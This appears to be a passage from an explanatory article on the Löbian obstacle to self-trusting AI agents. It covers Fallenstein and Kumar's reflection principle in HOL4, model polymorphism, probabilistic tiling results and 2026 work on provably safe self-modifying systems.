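Soundness alone isn't enough, because a model can interpret "Suc" as something other than the function that adds one. To build the special model, Fallenstein and Kumar use a function, `to_inner`, that represents each object of outer HOL by a set. They require only that different objects get different sets. A program then works through φ from its smallest parts upwards. For `Suc x`, it proves that the model's value for the inner expression is the set that represents the number `Suc x`, provided that "Suc" and "x" have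 the right values. To make sure they do, the program replays the user's definitions one at a time and gives each inner constant the meaning of its outer counterpart. The program is about 1,800 lines long, and another 1,000 lines of proofs support it.

The model needs a type, µ, that is large enough to hold all these sets. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that the size of µ is *strongly inaccessible*. This means that it is uncountable and that nothing smaller can reach it, either by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than µ smaller sets. With N for HOL's basic infinite type, the result is

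(µ is strongly inaccessible) ∧ (N is smaller than µ) ⇒ (inner HOL proves φ ⇒ φ).

The program can prove this for any φ that doesn't mention µ, including false ones such as 0 = 1. Löb's theorem still applies, but it causes no problem because proofs in inner HOL may not assume that µ is strongly inaccessible. Outer HOL with that assumption can therefore justify relying on HOL without it, which is one step of descending trust.

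Fallenstein and Kumar also proved that the new assumption implies the condition on sets that the earlier soundness proof relied on. Set theorists have long studied strongly inaccessible sizes, so the result gives some reassurance that Kumar and his colleagues had stated their condition correctly.

Fallenstein thought that people who worked only on the theory might misjudge where the practical difficulties lay. MIRI reports that the most important difficulty that earlier theory had not made obvious came from HOL's polymorphism. A polymorphic constant works at many types. Equality, for example, can compare two numbers or two lists, and the special model has to get every such case right. The program handles only the finitely many cases that occur in φ. It also has to label each set with a type, because otherwise it could represent a number and a list by the same set and confuse the two cases.

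HOL has a constant that picks an arbitrary object with a given property. HOL doesn't specify which object, but the constant has to pick the same one in the model as in outer HOL, so Fallenstein and Kumar also had to extend the earlier proof that a model exists.

The type µ can't be represented inside itself either. If φ mentions µ, the program produces the condition that µ is smaller than µ, which is impossible. This rules out the most obvious way of using the principle twice, which is to begin φ with "if µ is strongly inaccessible".

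### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the need for repeated reflection with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. A simple design accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe until it is replaced, and if a comparison of the code shows that the replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, is unchanged. Verifying this system requires a reflection principle only once.

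If updates may change the replacement mechanism too, each one needs a proof that covers every later version the new mechanism might let in. The basic principle can't be repeated for free. To justify relying on proofs that assume n inaccessible sizes nested inside one another, outer HOL has to assume n + 1 of them, so the assumptions run down with each update. *Model polymorphism* avoids this by leaving the number as a variable. In simplified notation, Fallenstein and Kumar define

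- LCA(0, S): the set S is at least as large as N.
- LCA(t+1, S): S is strongly inaccessible, and some smaller subset Q of S satisfies LCA(t, Q).

Write LCA(t) for LCA(t, µ), which means roughly that µ contains t nested inaccessible sizes. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof of

∀t. LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

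The reflection principle that Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 is

inner HOL proves "∀t. LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)"  ⇒  ∀t. LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v).

Suppose the engineers assume LCA(3) and want to show that the first version is safe for three updates. Any version v that it installs came with the required proof. By the reflection principle with t = 2, LCA(3) implies Safe(2, v), so v and its successors are safe for two more updates. Counting the update that installed v, that makes three. The same reasoning works for any number of updates, so if the first version also behaves safely before any update, the engineers have proved ∀t. LCA(t) → Safe(t, first version).

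That is the same formula the system requires for every update, so the same argument in the same logic can justify a later version. Each use of reflection raises the number in LCA by one, but each update lowers the number in Safe by one, so the two changes cancel.

Model polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox. Suppose the formula requires the agent to press the button within t steps, for every t. If the agent waits, its successor has one fewer step, and when t is 1 the successor has no steps left. The agent can't prove that waiting is acceptable for every t, so it presses the button.

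At the top, somebody still has to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show that if a *Mahlo cardinal* exists, then there is a model in which this assumption is true. A Mahlo cardinal is an inaccessible size so large that it has as many inaccessible sizes below it as it has members. They call its existence a much stronger assumption than they need, but not an unusual one in set theory.

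### Copies and notebooks

An agent that uses model polymorphism still can't trust itself in some everyday situations. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that runs out of memory and writes a theorem φ in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it once proved φ (□φ), but it can't infer φ from that.

An obvious remedy is to write down the proof as well and check it again. Bak's draft bases a design on this idea. Its agent accepts a statement only if the statement has a proof, no matter who found the proof. But a long proof might not fit in the notebook.

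Another proposal in *Vingean Reflection*, by Nik Weaver, lets the agent act on □φ, □□φ and so on as if each were φ. This solves the notebook problem but not the original one, because the agent can prove from a successor's program that some number of boxes precedes "safe", but not which number.

The workshop summary also describes a hypothetical agent that sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, work through a decision and choose an action. Copying the choice would save time, but model polymorphism lets an agent trust its copies only about later decisions. A commenter replies that the agent may be right to refuse to copy the choice. Someone could tell the agent that it is about to take a certain action. If it then inferred that the action must be safe and took it, the prediction would come true without anyone having checked that the action was safe.

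### Whether real agents face the obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares agree that no realistic agent would reason about its surroundings by proof alone, but they expect similar problems in other designs because the argument about the button requires only that the agent trust its successor enough. Their example is a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle but falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. This is good evidence that the paradox isn't limited to proofs, but weaker evidence that the obstacle isn't, since Löb's derivation depends on all three conditions holding exactly.

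Real agents have limited time, so they can search only for proofs up to a certain length. This doesn't avoid Löb's theorem, which has a version for bounded proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives that version from weaker assumptions than before and applies it to a case where the theorem is useful. Two copies of a program each look for a short proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. If "both cooperate" has a short enough proof, both copies will find it, so the statement is true. The logic can prove this implication from the program's code. The bounded theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists once the length limit is large enough, so both copies find it and cooperate.

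Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that a probabilistic agent would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first results of that kind. Its agents maximize expected score using *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that alters its own later choices.

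The reasoning is easy to see at the dam. Today's agent could rewrite its program to force a particular gate setting tomorrow. But tomorrow's agent will pick the best setting anyway, so forcing one can't improve the result. The theorem needs several assumptions to make this rigorous:

- A change to the program matters only through what the agent then does.
- Each change fixes exactly one later choice, and that choice is not another change to the program.
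- The agent's separate choices don't get in each other's way.
- The agent knows which rule it uses to make decisions.
- It can tell how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose.

Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They think it almost violates the principle that an agent can't predict its successor. An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace the assumption with an error that shrinks on average as the agent learns. Even without these difficulties, the theorem would show only that the agent has no incentive to change, which would also be true of an agent whose score rewarded flooding the town.

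An agent that believes, from outside its logic, that the logic is sound has a new system, which includes that belief but not a belief in its own soundness. A reply to *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* correctly raises this objection to the paper's argument that such a belief removes the obstacle. The added belief gives the agent one step of descending trust, which is enough only if the successor uses the old logic without that belief.

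The most practical way out is to keep the trusted part fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, would be more excited about work that assumes a "fixed meta level" and lets only the rest of the AI become more powerful. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly suggests forbidding the second agent to act and using it only to help find proofs. The original agent can then check each proof itself and never needs line 2. The suggester-verifier design that Fallenstein and Soares describe works this way as long as only the suggester improves. The dam's owners probably want the new machine mainly for a faster suggester. The obstacle returns when the agent must use its own proofs to justify replacing its verifier or its logic.

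### Self-modifying systems in 2026

Recent work on self-improving AI mostly accepts the obstacle and weakens the requirement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor, for a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can correctly decide, for every agent and every proposed change, whether the change is an improvement. This is a separate limit that would remain even if an agent could trust its own logic.

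*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system that can change its own rules while it runs. The system is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level determines how the one below it behaves. Every change needs a proof, accepted by Lean's kernel, that the new rules extend the old ones without altering results that programs already had.

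In Amin's example, a change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because nobody can prove that it leaves old results unchanged. This requirement is easier to meet than line 2 because a proof about one particular change can establish it, without any general claim that whatever later versions prove will be true.

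The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if the level above approves. Amin leaves open the proof theory of repeated reflection, which would cover how far such a tower of levels can justify its own changes.
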